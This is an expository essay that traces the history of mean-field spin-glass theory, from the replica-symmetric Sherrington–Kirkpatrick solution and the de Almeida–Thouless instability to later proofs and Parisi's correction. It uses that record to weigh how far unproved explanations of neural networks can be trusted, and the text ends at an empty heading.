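# What the record of mean-field spin-glass theory teaches about explaining neural networks without proofs

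## Spin glasses, random constraints and the aim of explanation

Mean-field spin-glass theory is a branch of statistical physics about large systems of simple parts that interact at random and in conflict with one another. It began in the 1970s as an attempt to describe certain magnetic alloys, and physicists later applied its calculations to optimisation problems and simple learning machines. Most of those calculations were not proofs. They relied on the replica method, which works with several copies of a system, and the cavity method, which adds or removes a single variable. In *Information-theoretic thresholds from the cavity method*, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues (2016) call the cavity method "utterly non-rigorous" but also list predictions from it that mathematicians had already confirmed. Other predictions turned out to be wrong. The field therefore has a long record of unproved explanations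 that people later checked, which the study of neural networks mostly lacks.

### Energy, entropy and free energy

A configuration is one complete assignment of values to all the variables of a system. In the simplest magnetic models each variable is a spin, a small magnet that points up (+1) or down (−1), so $N$ spins have $2^N$ configurations. An energy function $E$ attaches a number to each configuration $s$, and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly that number affects the odds of finding the system there. At equilibrium the odds follow the Gibbs distribution, also known as the Boltzmann distribution:

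$$P(s)=\frac{e^{-\beta E(s)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{s}e^{-\beta E(s)},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{T}.$$

At high temperature all configurations are about equally likely. Near zero temperature almost all the probability sits on the configurations of lowest energy.

The normalising sum $Z$ is the partition function, and it is more useful than it looks. Define the entropy as $S=-\sum_s P(s)\log P(s)$. If $m$ configurations share the probability equally, this comes to $\log m$, so entropy measures on a logarithmic scale how many configurations are in play. Now take the logarithm of the Gibbs formula, average it over configurations and rearrange:

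$$-T\log Z=\langle E\rangle-TS,$$

where $\langle E\rangle$ is the average energy. The left-hand side is the free energy, which physicists usually divide by $N$ and quote per variable. Anyone who can compute it at every temperature gets the typical energy and the entropy by differentiating.

A system of three spins illustrates this. Suppose each pair contributes +1 to the energy when its two spins agree and −1 when they disagree. Two of the eight configurations, all up and all down, have energy 3. The other six each contain one agreeing pair and have energy −1. So $Z=2e^{-3\beta}+6e^{\beta}$, and as the temperature falls, the second term dominates and the free energy approaches $-1-T\log 6$. The lowest energy is −1, and the zero-temperature entropy is $\log 6$ because six configurations have that energy.

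The free energy also helps with optimisation problems. $Z$ has $2^N$ terms, none larger than the term for the lowest energy, so the free energy is at most $NT\log 2$ below that energy. This difference goes to zero as $T$ does. Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, uses this bound to turn a formula for the free energy into one for the best value any configuration attains.

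### Random couplings and random constraints

No configuration of the three spins above satisfies every pair, which physicists call frustration. More generally, each pair of spins has a coupling, a number that is positive if agreement lowers the energy and negative if disagreement does. In *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, Castellani and Cavagna define a frustrated system as one with a loop around which the product of the couplings is negative. If you fix one spin on such a loop and set each subsequent spin to suit the one before it, you will need to flip the first spin when you get back to it.

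A spin glass is full of such loops because its couplings are random. In the original materials, alloys such as copper with a little manganese, the magnetic atoms sit at random places in a non-magnetic metal. *Spin Glasses* (Tahriri, Mahdikhah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the interaction between two of these atoms changes sign with distance, so some pairs tend to align and others to point in opposite directions. When the alloy cools, each spin freezes in some direction, but the directions have no overall pattern and the sample has no net magnetisation. The positions of the atoms, and hence the couplings, stay fixed while the spins fluctuate. Fixed random properties like these are called the system's disorder.

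A random constraint problem is the same kind of object. Take $N$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of, say, three randomly chosen variables to have a stated value. The problem is to determine whether one assignment can satisfy every clause. Let the energy be the number of violated clauses. The clauses are the disorder, an assignment is a configuration, and the list is satisfiable exactly when the lowest energy is zero, in which case the entropy at zero temperature counts the solutions. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) describes this correspondence for optimisation problems in general, where an instance of the problem corresponds to a sample of material and its cost function to an energy. The paper extends the correspondence to learning, where the configuration is the list of a network's weights,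 the training examples are the disorder, and the energy is the number of examples that the network gets wrong.

### Mean-field models and large systems

In a real alloy, some spins are close together and others far apart, which makes the system very hard to analyse. Mean-field models leave out this geometry. In the best-known one, which David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed in 1975, each of $N$ spins interacts with every other through independent Gaussian couplings $J_{ij}$ of variance $1/N$, and the energy is $-\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j$. Montanari defines a mean-field model more generally as one where, for any handful of configurations, the joint distribution of their energies depends only on how often each combination of values occurs across the variables, not on which variables take those values. Random constraint problems also fit this definition, even when each variable appears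 in only a few clauses, because the variables in each clause are chosen at random.

What then distinguishes one pair of configurations from another is mainly their overlap,

$$q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i s'_i,$$

which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they agree on half the spins and −1 if they are opposite. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model a two-line calculation gives the covariance of the two energies, over the random couplings, as $(Nq^2-1)/2$. Nothing about the pair enters except $q$. Overlap also describes how the Gibbs distribution spreads its probability. Draw two configurations independently for the same disorder. If their overlap is nearly always the same number, a single value describes the typical relation between configurations; if it takes several values with appreciable probability, the configurations fall into groups, and the calculation has to allow for that.

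Mean-field models leave out geometry, so proving a mean-field formula establishes a result about the model but doesn't show that it holds for a real material. In 2005, Castellani and Cavagna described whether the mean-field picture has any validity for spin glasses in three dimensions as one of the most challenging open problems in the field.

Physicists also take $N$ to infinity, holding ratios such as the number of clauses per variable constant. One reason is that sharp transitions exist only in that limit. For finite $N$, the partition function of a model with discrete variables is a finite sum of exponentials, so its logarithm varies smoothly with temperature, as Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) point out in *Statistical physics of inference*. The other reason is self-averaging. A quantity self-averages if the probability that it differs from its mean over the disorder by more than any fixed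 amount goes to zero as $N$ grows. Two large samples of a self-averaging system therefore behave alike even though their couplings differ, and a theorist can learn about a particular sample by averaging over all possible ones.

For materials with geometry, a simple argument shows that the free energy per variable self-averages. The sample can be divided into large blocks whose free energies add up, with negligible contributions from the boundaries, and an average of many independent terms fluctuates little. Mean-field models have no such geometry, so this argument does not apply, but Montanari notes that a standard inequality for Gaussian variables proves self-averaging in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. Proving that the average converges to a limit was much harder. Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli did so in 2002, more than 25 years after physicists began calculating that limit.

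### Two ways to average

The partition function does not in general self-average, even where its logarithm does. It grows or shrinks exponentially with $N$, so a few exceptional samples can swamp its mean. A toy case makes the point. Let $Z$ equal 1 with probability 0.99 and 1,000,000 with probability 0.01. The mean of $Z$ is

$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000=10{,}000.99,$$

and its logarithm to base 10 is 4.00. Average the logarithms instead and the result is $0.99\times 0+0.01\times 6=0.06$. The first figure corresponds to a partition function of about 10,000, a value that no sample has. The second corresponds to about 1.15, close to what 99 samples in 100 show. More than 99.9 per cent of the mean of $Z$ comes from the one sample in a hundred that an experimenter would hardly ever meet.

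The average of the logarithm is called the quenched average, and the logarithm of the average is called the annealed average. The terms come from metallurgy. The annealed calculation is correct if the disorder changes about as fast as the spins do, so that both fluctuate together. In a spin glass the disorder is fixed, and the quenched average describes a typical instance.

The gap between the quenched and annealed free energies can persist in large systems, even as exceptional samples become rarer. Zdeborová and Krzakala give an example in which $Z$ is $e^{-\beta N}$ with probability $1/N$ and $e^{-2\beta N}$ otherwise. As $N$ grows, the quenched free energy per variable tends to 2, but the annealed one tends to 1 because the exceptional values of $Z$ are larger by a factor exponential in $N$, which outweighs their $1/N$ probability.

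The annealed average is usually easy to compute and the quenched one usually very hard, because the quenched average is of the logarithm of a sum, not of the sum itself. Much of the ingenuity in spin-glass theory goes into getting around that logarithm. The annealed result still gives a rigorous bound on one side, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. In a constraint problem, if the average number of solutions tends to zero, then almost every instance has none. The converse fails because, as in the toy case, a huge average number of solutions may come from a few instances while most have none.

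### What a derivation leaves open

Physicists typically derive a quenched free energy without proving several of the steps. They assume that the limit exists. With the replica method, as Zecchina and Perrupato explain, they compute a formula for a whole number $n$ of copies, extend it to $n$ near zero, and exchange the order of two limits along the way. They also have to guess the pattern of overlaps among the copies. The cavity method avoids the copies, but in its basic form it assumes that the neighbours of a variable are independent once that variable is removed. Zdeborová and Krzakala describe such assumptions as correct and productive but "not always easy to prove". That is fair to the successes, but it does not explain how to tell beforehand whether a given assumption is correct.

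A theorem removes that doubt because it states its hypotheses, and its conclusion holds without exception whenever they are met. But most theorems in this field concern infinite $N$ and give little guidance about a given finite system. Montanari describes testing for hidden communities in a network by comparing a computed value with the proved limit. The theorem guarantees that any fixed positive margin of error will work for a large enough network, but it gives no way to choose the margin for a particular network.

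Proof is also slow. According to *Charting the replica symmetric phase* (2017), physicists could apply the cavity method to a new model almost routinely, while mathematicians still mostly had to devise rigorous arguments model by model. In *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, Montanari and Sen (2022) recommend learning the unproved techniques alongside the proved ones, partly because "properly used" they reach the correct answer with far less work. They cite Archimedes, who found geometrical results by reasoning from mechanics and proved them afterwards. But it is hard to know what counts as proper use before there is a proof.

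Later work can show that a prediction is right, right within limits, or wrong. It is right if the answer holds throughout the range for which it was derived. It is right within limits if the answer holds in only part of that range, or only as an approximation or a bound. It is wrong if the true answer differs in the case the derivation was meant to cover. The annealed average, taken as a prediction of the quenched average, is right within limits, because in mean-field models the two free energies agree in the high-temperature phase, where the spins have not frozen, but generally differ at low temperature. A prediction that matches simulations but has no proof may deserve a good deal of confidence, though whether it is right remains unsettled. These labels apply to predictions rather than methods, since the same method can succeed on one model and fail on a similar one.

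### The question about networks

Proofs about trained neural networks are rarely available, so someone has to judge when an unproved explanation can be relied on. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe network verification as an open problem. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained guaranteed bounds for individual layers of small language models but report that the verifiers do not yet scale to a full model. Checking every input is infeasible because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes, the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. AI systems have become strong at formal proof, a change that *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026)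 dates to late 2025, but they still need a useful statement that can be proved. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that for large networks such statements will be too weak, because a proof must allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts, including incidental ones. The alternatives are immature. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a network's internal workings, "largely a qualitative science". Paul Christiano, ARC's director, observes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that one can measure how often a current model solves a class of mathematics problems but cannot derive that rate from how the model works. He contrasts this with physics and mathematics, where surprising results of computations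 have nearly always eventually been explained, and one of his examples is a search algorithm run on a random satisfiability problem. Treating the record of spin-glass predictions as evidence about explanations of neural networks is an inference that goes further than his argument.

The judgement matters in practice when a developer must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If part of that argument rests on an explanation of what a network computes that nobody can yet prove, a reviewer needs grounds for accepting or rejecting the explanation without waiting thirty years for a theorem.

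## The 1975 spin-glass solution and how it failed

In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson published a theory of spin glasses that relied on replicas and several approximations. David Sherrington, a former student of Edwards, wanted to know whether the approximations were sound. According to *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (Charbonneau, 2022), a history based on letters and interviews, Sherrington looked for a model he could solve exactly and chose one where every spin interacts with every other, because a mean-field treatment should be exact there. He let the spins point only up or down, instead of in any direction as Edwards and Anderson had, because the algebra looked simpler. Scott Kirkpatrick joined him that autumn and solved the equations numerically, and they published the result as *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975). The model was solvable,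 but their solution was wrong at low temperature, and they said in the paper that there was a problem.

### Averaging copies of the system

For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model, with its energy $-\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j$, the aim is to find the quenched average of $\log Z$. The replica method starts from the identity

$$\log Z=\lim_{n\to 0}\frac{Z^n-1}{n},$$

which holds because $Z^n=e^{n\log Z}$ is close to $1+n\log Z$ when $n$ is small. If $Z=100$, for example, $n=0.001$ gives 4.616, and $\log 100$ is 4.605. Averaging over the disorder then gives $\mathbb{E}\log Z=\lim_{n\to0}\frac1n\log\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$, so the logarithm has moved outside the average.

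For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ is the partition function of $n$ copies of the system that share the same couplings and do not interact:

$$Z^n=\sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n}\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\sum_{a=1}^n s^a_is^a_j\Big).$$

Each coupling now appears in a simple exponential, and for a Gaussian of variance $1/N$ the average of $e^{xJ}$ is $e^{x^2/2N}$. Applying this to every coupling and collecting terms gives, up to a factor that does not depend on $N$,

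$$\mathbb{E}[Z^n]\simeq\sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n}\exp\Big(\frac{n\beta^2N}{4}+\frac{\beta^2N}{2}\sum_{a<b}q_{ab}^2\Big),\qquad q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_i s_i^as_i^b.$$

The couplings have disappeared, but the copies now attract one another, because couplings that favour a configuration in one copy favour it in all the others. The rest of the calculation depends on the matrix of overlaps between copies.

The spins at different sites still interact through the squared overlaps. To separate them, Montanari and Sen use the fact that $e^{x^2/2}$ is the average of $e^{xg}$ over a standard Gaussian $g$, which turns each square into a linear term at the price of one new variable $Q_{ab}$ per pair of copies. All $N$ sites then contribute the same factor, and

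$$\mathbb{E}[Z^n]\simeq\int e^{N S(Q)}\,dQ,$$

$$S(Q)=\frac{n\beta^2}{4}-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a<b}Q_{ab}^2+\log\sum_{\sigma^1,\dots,\sigma^n=\pm1}\exp\Big(\beta^2\sum_{a<b}Q_{ab}\sigma^a\sigma^b\Big).$$

When $N$ is large, almost all of the integral comes from near the matrix that maximises $S$. The saddle-point approximation keeps only this contribution, so the problem is now a search for $n(n-1)/2$ numbers instead of a sum over $2^{nN}$ terms.

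### One overlap for every pair

Relabelling the copies leaves $S$ unchanged. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick, like Edwards and Anderson before them, assumed that the dominant matrix is also unchanged by relabelling, so that $Q_{ab}=q$ for every pair of different copies. This assumption is called replica symmetry (RS). It holds automatically for one or two copies, because there is at most one pair.

Under this assumption the exponent in the last term depends only on the sum of the $n$ spins. A second use of the Gaussian identity separates them, and the term becomes

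$$-\frac{n\beta^2q}{2}+\log\mathbb{E}_z\big[(2\cosh\beta\sqrt q\,z)^n\big],$$

with $z$ a standard Gaussian. Here $n$ is just a number in a formula and no longer has to be whole. Dividing $S$ by $n$ and letting $n$ go to zero yields the RS prediction for $\log Z$ per spin:

$$\Phi_{\rm RS}=\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2+\mathbb{E}_z\log\big(2\cosh\beta\sqrt q\,z\big).$$

The free energy per spin is $-T\Phi_{\rm RS}$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

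$$q=\mathbb{E}_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z).$$

Physically, the equation describes each spin in a random effective field of variance $q$. The spin's average direction in that field is $\tanh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)$, and the mean square of these averages is again $q$. For $T\ge1$ the only solution is $q=0$, and $\Phi_{\rm RS}$ reduces to the annealed value $\log2+\beta^2/4$. Below $T=1$ a positive solution appears, and the spins freeze.

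The saddle-point approximation uses the maximum of $S$, but the correct $q$ here minimises $\Phi_{\rm RS}$. The number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, is negative when $n$ lies between 0 and 1, so contributions from pairs change sign. Montanari and Sen present the minimisation rule as a heuristic and later justify it with a different argument.

### An impossible entropy

The trouble shows up near zero temperature. Since $1-\tanh^2=\operatorname{sech}^2$, the equation for $q$ says that $1-q$ is the average of $\operatorname{sech}^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z)$. This function is appreciable only when $z$ is within about $T$ of zero, where the Gaussian density is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The integral of $\operatorname{sech}^2$ is 2, so

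$$1-q\approx\frac{2T}{\sqrt{2\pi}}=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,T.$$

The first term of $\Phi_{\rm RS}$ therefore tends to $\frac14\cdot\frac2\pi=\frac1{2\pi}$. In the second term $\log(2\cosh x)$ is nearly $|x|$, and the average of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. With $\sqrt q\approx1-\frac12(1-q)$, this term comes to $\sqrt{2/\pi}/T-1/\pi$. Adding the two,

$$\Phi_{\rm RS}\approx\frac1T\sqrt{\frac2\pi}-\frac1{2\pi}.$$

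$\log Z$ per spin is minus the energy over $T$, plus the entropy. So the RS solution has a ground-state energy of $-\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx-0.798$ per spin and a zero-temperature entropy of $-1/(2\pi)\approx-0.159$. *New technique for replica symmetry breaking with application to the SK-model* (2008) gives a general relation in which this entropy equals $-\chi^2/4$, where $\chi$ is the susceptibility within a single valley of the energy landscape. In the RS solution $\chi=(1-q)/T=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which gives the same entropy.

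The entropy of a system of discrete spins, $-\sum P\log P$, cannot be negative, because no probability exceeds 1 and each term is therefore zero or positive. An entropy of −0.159 per spin at zero temperature would mean that a sample of 100 spins had about $10^{-7}$ ground states (configurations of lowest energy).

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *50 years of spin glass theory*, recall the negative entropy as the sign of "a serious procedural error". They were lucky to get it, because it would not have been a contradiction if Sherrington had kept Edwards and Anderson's vector spins. Those spins can point in any direction, so their entropy is the logarithm of a volume of configurations, which can be negative when the volume is small.

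David Thouless, who refereed the paper, at first suspected an algebra mistake. According to Charbonneau, Thouless redid the calculation, had others check it, and found nothing wrong. He accepted "solvable" as a description of the model, but not "exactly solvable".

A negative entropy proves that the RS solution is wrong, but a positive one doesn't show that it is right. In zero field the RS formula is wrong at every temperature below 1, yet the RS entropy is $\log2-\frac14\approx0.443$ at $T=1$ and is still well above zero just below that temperature.

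### The simulated ground state

In 1978 Kirkpatrick and Sherrington published a second discrepancy. They minimised the energy in simulated samples of increasing size and extrapolated to infinite $N$. Charbonneau gives their estimate as −0.76 with an uncertainty of 0.01, which is about 5 per cent above the RS value of −0.798. (Their 2025 retrospective calls the simulated energy the lower of the two, which is true only of its magnitude.)

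On its own, this was weaker evidence than the entropy. The same simulations had revealed an energy landscape with many valleys where a computer search for the lowest energy can get stuck, so a simulated minimum above the prediction could reflect a poor search. Still, the gap was nearly four times the stated uncertainty, and the entropy had already discredited the formula at zero temperature. Later work removed the doubt about the search. Kobe (2003), in *Ground-state energy and frustration of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model and related models*, computed exact ground states for samples of up to 90 spins and extrapolated to −0.7636 ± 0.0004, close to the value that Giorgio Parisi's corrected solution had given by 1980.

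### The stability test

Thouless suspected the cause well before he could demonstrate it. In letters of late 1975, which Charbonneau quotes, he told Edwards that it was "not so much the n=0 business which worries me", and told Anderson that he suspected the assumption of equal overlaps. In 1977 he gave the problem to a new graduate student, Jairo de Almeida, and their paper came out the following year.

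The idea is to ask whether the symmetric matrix is really a maximum of $S$, in the sense appropriate to small $n$, or only looks like one because nobody has tried moving away from it asymmetrically. Let $Q_{ab}=q+\eta_{ab}$, with the small changes $\eta_{ab}$ adding up to zero for each copy, so that some pairs of copies move closer together and others further apart. Expanding $S$ to second order and taking $n$ to zero in the coefficient gives a change of

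$$-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\Big[1-\beta^2(1-2q+r)\Big]\sum_{a<b}\eta_{ab}^2,\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_z\tanh^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z).$$

The combination $1-2q+r$ is the average of $(1-\tanh^2)^2$, or $\operatorname{sech}^4$. If the square bracket is negative, the symmetric point is unstable, because letting the overlaps differ increases $S$. De Almeida and Thouless also allowed for a uniform magnetic field. Writing $h$ for the field divided by the temperature, the condition for stability is

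$$\alpha=\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\operatorname{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)\le1,\qquad q=\mathbb{E}_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h).$$

The boundary $\alpha=1$ is the de Almeida–Thouless (AT) line.

In zero field and above $T=1$, $q$ is zero and the condition reduces to $\beta\le1$. The RS solution is unstable at every temperature below $T=1$, and the instability grows as $T$ falls, with $\alpha$ roughly $0.53/T$ when $T$ is small. A magnetic field stabilises the solution. At each temperature below 1, a strong enough field brings $\alpha$ down to 1, and de Almeida and Thouless predicted that the RS solution would be correct in any stronger field.

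This was far more informative than the entropy because it covered the whole range of temperatures and fields and identified the step at fault. It did not prove that the RS formula was correct on the stable side of the line, though, because stability against small changes does not rule out a better solution elsewhere.

### A proof after 48 years

Mathematicians settled the zero-field case first. Michael Aizenman, Joel Lebowitz and David Ruelle proved in 1987 that the RS formula holds there at high temperature, and Fabio Toninelli proved in 2002 that it fails wherever $\alpha>1$, with or without a field. No one had yet proved that it holds wherever $\alpha\le1$ in a positive field. Aukosh Jagannath and Ian Tobasco proved this in 2017 for all but a bounded part of the region. In 2022, Christian Brennecke and Horng-Tzer Yau gave a more direct proof for a smaller region, where the condition $\alpha\le1$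 holds with $\operatorname{sech}^2$ in place of $\operatorname{sech}^4$.

Lopatto (2026), in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida–Thouless line in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model*, proved the rest with help from large language models, including suggestions for arguments. The proof starts from Parisi's formula, which Michel Talagrand had proved in 2006. Under this formula, $\log Z$ per spin tends to the minimum of a functional over all probability distributions of the overlap. Replica symmetry is the case where the minimising distribution puts all its weight on a single value $q$. Jagannath and Tobasco had found a way to check whether a candidate distribution is the minimiser. They used the candidate to construct a function $G(t)$ on overlaps $t$ between 0 and 1, and the candidate is the minimiser exactly when $G$ takes its lowest value at every overlap in the candidate's support. Lopatto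 therefore had to show that, for the single-point candidate, $G$ is lowest at $t=q$.

The slope of $G$ at $t$ is proportional to $t-m(t)$, where $m(t)$ is the average square of a quantity that the Parisi equations determine, and $m(q)=q$. So $G$ has its minimum at $q$ if $m(t)$ is at least $t$ below $q$ and at most $t$ above it. Below $q$, a standard inequality that bounds the variance of a function of a Gaussian by its mean squared slope gives

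$$m(t)-t\ge(1-\alpha)(q-t),$$

and the right-hand side cannot be negative when $\alpha\le1$. Above $q$, it is enough that $m$ rises with a slope of at most 1. This is easy when $\beta^2(1-q)\le1$. In the remaining cases Lopatto first proved that $h<\beta^2q$ and then used it to bound the slope by $\alpha e^{-\beta^2(t-q)/2}$.

A few months later Kusuoka and Nakajima (2026), in *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, gave another proof that does not rely on Parisi's formula for the limit, though it borrows from Lopatto's argument. They also formalised it in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their result also covers finite systems. In any closed and bounded set of temperatures and fields strictly inside the AT region, the average of $\log Z$ per spin differs from the RS formula by at most a constant divided by $N$, and the overlap of two configurations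 fluctuates around $q$ by about $1/\sqrt N$. The fluctuations of the rescaled overlap diverge as the temperature and field approach the AT line, so the instability that de Almeida and Thouless computed for a fictitious number of copies corresponds to a measurable property of real samples.

For the SK model, then, the RS solution of 1975 is right within limits, and the 1978 calculation of those limits is right.

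### When a better solution lies far away

The AT test generalises naturally to other models. In a p-spin model, the energy is a sum over groups of $p$ spins, and each group has its own random coupling, so SK is the case $p=2$. A mixed model adds several such energies together. The energies of two configurations with overlap $r$ have covariance $N\xi_0(r)$, where the function $\xi_0$ depends on the model and is $r^2/2$ for SK. Jagannath and Tobasco proposed a version of $\alpha$ for all these models and conjectured that it also marks the exact limit of replica symmetry. They proved that a model with $\alpha>1$ is never replica symmetric.

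The converse is false. Mourrat and Schertzer (2026), in *On the local nature of the de Almeida-Thouless line*, take the SK model in zero field and add a strong interaction among groups of three or more spins:

$$\xi_0(r)=\frac{r^2}{2}+\frac{(Cr)^p}{p},\qquad p\ge3.$$

The test depends on the curvature of $\xi_0$ at the candidate overlap, which here is $q=0$. The added term has no curvature at zero, so $\alpha=\beta^2$ however large $C$ is, and the model passes at every temperature above 1. But at any fixed temperature, a large enough $C$ breaks replica symmetry.

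They prove this with a bound on the free energy, but for many values of $C$ the entropy argument of 1975 is enough. In zero field a replica-symmetric solution of this model must have the annealed free energy, so its entropy per spin is $\log2-\beta^2\xi_0(1)/2$. With $p=3$, $C=3$ and $T=2$, this comes to $0.693-1.188=-0.494$, which is impossible. Here $\alpha=0.25$, well inside the supposedly safe region, so the crude entropy check finds a failure that the more refined check misses.

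To see how this happens, consider a simpler model from Montanari and Sen, with three-spin interactions and continuous variables on a sphere. Relative to its value at $q=0$, the RS function is

$$-\frac{\beta^2q^3}{4}+\frac{q}{2(1-q)}+\frac12\log(1-q).$$

For small $q$ this function is about $q^2/4$ at any temperature, so $q=0$ is always a local minimum. At $\beta=3$ the function is about 0.0006 at $q=0.1$ but falls to −0.207 by $q=0.7$. Since the correct solution minimises the function, $q=0$ cannot be right, but checking only nearby values of $q$ would not reveal that. As the temperature falls, the distant minimum becomes the deeper one without $q=0$ first becoming unstable.

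Mourrat and Schertzer show that the test also fails if we search all values of $q$ and apply it at the best one. In their model, just below the temperature at which replica symmetry ends, $q=0$ is still the unique best choice among all RS solutions and still has $\alpha<1$. The better solution breaks replica symmetry by assigning probability to more than one overlap, so a search over single values of $q$ cannot find it.

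The AT condition concerns only the curvature at $q$ of the function $G$ from the proof, but the 1975 solution is correct only if $G(q)$ is the lowest value of $G$ between 0 and 1. Most of Lopatto's work was showing that the local condition implies the global one in the SK model, which Mourrat and Schertzer had listed as an open question in February 2026. Until Lopatto showed this, nobody had established the special feature of the SK model that the test's success depended on.

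### The limit of zero copies

The negative entropy might equally have meant that the replica method was unsound, since any of the method's strange steps could in principle have produced the error.

The identity for the logarithm is not one of them. Charbonneau traces it to the mathematician Frigyes Riesz, who used it shortly after 1928 to prove a theorem about averages. Riesz let a real number $n$ go to zero, but physicists can compute $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ only for whole numbers and have to guess a formula for the values in between. Mark Kac, who used the idea in 1968 for a chain of oscillators with random masses, called this extension "extremely reasonable", and one of his postdocs checked that it reproduced a known answer. Edwards hardly worried about the extension in his work on rubber.

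In general the extension is not unique. The function $\sin\pi n$ is zero at every whole number, so adding it to a formula changes none of the values that anyone can compute. But it changes the slope at $n=0$ by $\pi$, and that slope is what the method is supposed to calculate. A theorem of Fritz Carlson rules out this ambiguity for functions that grow slowly enough, but in the SK model $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ grows at least as fast as $e^{\beta^2Nn^2/4}$, which is too fast for the theorem to apply.

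A separate worry is that the calculation exchanges two limits. By definition, $n$ should go to zero at a fixed number of spins $N$ before $N$ goes to infinity, but the saddle-point approximation needs $N$ to be large first. *Interpolating the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick replica trick* (2011) explicitly states that both the 1975 solution and Parisi's assume this exchange is valid. The exchange fails in Zdeborová and Krzakala's example, where a few samples have an exponentially larger $Z$ than the rest. If $N$ goes to infinity first, those samples dominate $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ for every positive $n$, and the calculation returns the annealed value instead of the quenched one.

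Leo van Hemmen and Richard Palmer examined this exchange for the SK model in 1979 and, as Charbonneau reports, found no problem with it. One can see why from the way $\log Z$ fluctuates. In the SK model the probability that $\log Z$ per spin differs from its mean by a fixed amount falls exponentially with $N$, not merely as $1/N$, so exceptional samples lose their influence as $n$ shrinks. The standard Gaussian inequality behind that statement also gives, for every $n>0$,

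$$0\le\frac1{nN}\log\mathbb{E}[Z^n]-\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z\le\frac{n\beta^2}{4}.$$

The bound on the right does not involve $N$, so the two limits can trade places.

If the RS formula for $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ were correct for all small positive $n$, it would give the correct free energy. It doesn't, so it must already be wrong at fractional $n$, before the limit is taken. Choosing the wrong extension from the whole numbers and choosing the wrong saddle point at fractional $n$ are two descriptions of the same mistake. Charbonneau also makes this connection, saying that the extension is well defined if all pairs of copies are equivalent and that the difficulties begin when they are not.

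An independent calculation supports this diagnosis. Anderson, Thouless and Palmer (2005), in *Solution of ‘solvable model of a spin glass’*, a reprint of work they submitted in 1976, solved the SK model without replicas. Their solution is identical to Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's at and above the freezing temperature. The two differ below it, where the replica-free solution remains physically sensible down to zero temperature. If the step $n\to0$ were the error, we would not expect the replica method to succeed at high temperature and fail exactly where the symmetric saddle point becomes unstable.

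A failure in another field was harder to dismiss because the exact answer was known. In 1985 Jacobus Verbaarschot and Martin Zirnbauer used replicas to calculate the correlations between nearby eigenvalues of a large random matrix. The exact answer contains an oscillating part, which the replica calculation did not reproduce. In 1999 Alex Kamenev and Marc Mézard recovered the oscillations by including further saddle points that break the symmetry between copies. Eugene Kanzieper later obtained the exact result without a saddle-point approximation, using equations that link the averages for different whole numbers of copies. All three kept the limit $n\to0$ and attributed the failure to how people had evaluated $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$. However, Kamenev and Mézard knew which answer they needed. Their calculation shows that replicas can give the right result, but not that someone without the exact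 answer would have known which saddle points to include.

Physicists working on spin glasses mostly blamed the symmetry assumption and kept the method, a reaction that Montanari and Sen call surprising. Keeping the method turned out well, but giving up the symmetry was not enough by itself. Alan Bray and Michael Moore divided the copies into two groups and found a stable solution, but it failed the more elementary requirement that $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ tend to 1 as $n$ goes to zero, which follows from $Z^0 = 1$. Parisi recalls in his *Nobel Lecture* (2023) that de Almeida and Thouless had found the mistake but could not suggest the form of the correct matrix, and that the space of non-symmetric matrices is very large.

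## Parisi's correction, the cavity method and their proof

Giorgio Parisi found a workable family of matrices in 1979. He divided the $n$ copies into groups of $m$ and gave two copies overlap $q_1$ if they were in the same group and a smaller overlap $q_0$ if they were not. This is one-step replica symmetry breaking (1RSB). Where one step was not enough, he split every group into smaller groups with a larger overlap, repeated the split, and finally let the number of steps go to infinity. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, reads the proposal as a response to the instability that de Almeida and Thouless had found and to signs that the SK model has a great many metastable states. Parisi had no proof that the right matrix belonged to his family.

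### Groups within groups

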